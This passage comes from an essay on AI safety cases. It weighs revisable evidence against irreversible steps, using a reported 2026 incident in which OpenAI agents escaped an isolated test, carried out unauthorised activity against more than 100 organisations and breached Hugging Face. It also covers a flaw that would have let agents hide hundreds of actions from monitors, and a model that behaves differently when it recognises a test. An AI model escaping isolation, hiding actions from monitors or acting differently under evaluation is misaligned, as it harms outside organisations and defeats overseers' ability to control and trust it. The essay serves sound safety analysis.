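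When OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Responders then have 30 minutes to judge an alert. Under the rules OpenAI published in November, the models' output in research work stops within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The whole response would take about an hour, which would have been fast enough in July.

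This replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring in response to the same attack. METR and a second evaluator, Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). There is also no reason to expect the next group of agents to take 30 hours.

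### When exposure is limited

The argument for accepting revisable evidence is that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that no existing test had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had insisted on evidence that nothing could overturn, it would not have started the internal use or discovered these failures.

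However, "exposure is limited" is itself a premise. OpenAI published that account on 20 July, one day before it disclosed that models in a supposedly isolated test had attacked another company. It later informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. None of them had agreed to take part in an experiment. thezvi considers some expected damage acceptable if it stays well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer does pay, but sees unlimited damage as very different.

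A defender of limited exposure can reply that developers should enforce the limits more strictly and check them separately. OpenAI, for example, now argues for training frontier models without live internet access. For the company, this could mean starting with a few customers, after copying their data elsewhere and testing that the copies can be restored. The size of the possible loss would then depend on the copies and the number of customers, not on whether the explanation is right, which would make revisable evidence much easier to accept.

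### When one failure is final

Some decisions can't be undone when the explanation behind them is overturned. Releasing a model's weights is a mild example. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed an open model for more safety checks because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, the release could not be taken back, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. At the extreme, people could permanently lose control of an AI system. For a step like that, a promise to update the safety case later has no value, because later correction can't reduce the harm from a wrong explanation. An opponent of revisable evidence concludes that it should never support such a step.

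One reply is that this standard would exclude every safety case, since even a proof about a network supports a claim about the world only defeasibly. A more practical reply is to split the approach to the final step into smaller steps and require the evidence before each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a November 2026 proposal of this kind. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each limit. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also wants the whole industry to share the standards, because its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

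Smaller steps help only if a premise that is going to fail does so visibly at an early step. The premise of isolation did not, at least for Anthropic, whose isolation failures went unnoticed for months. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Measurements of behaviour could then stay reassuring until the last step.

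A heuristic explanation would be less exposed to this problem in one respect. If it misses some structure in the weights, that structure is already there when the company submits its case, so people can look for it while the model is switched off instead of waiting for the model to do something wrong. But they can't know in advance how long the search will take, and if the explanation misses a fact about the customers or the attackers, they won't find it in the weights.
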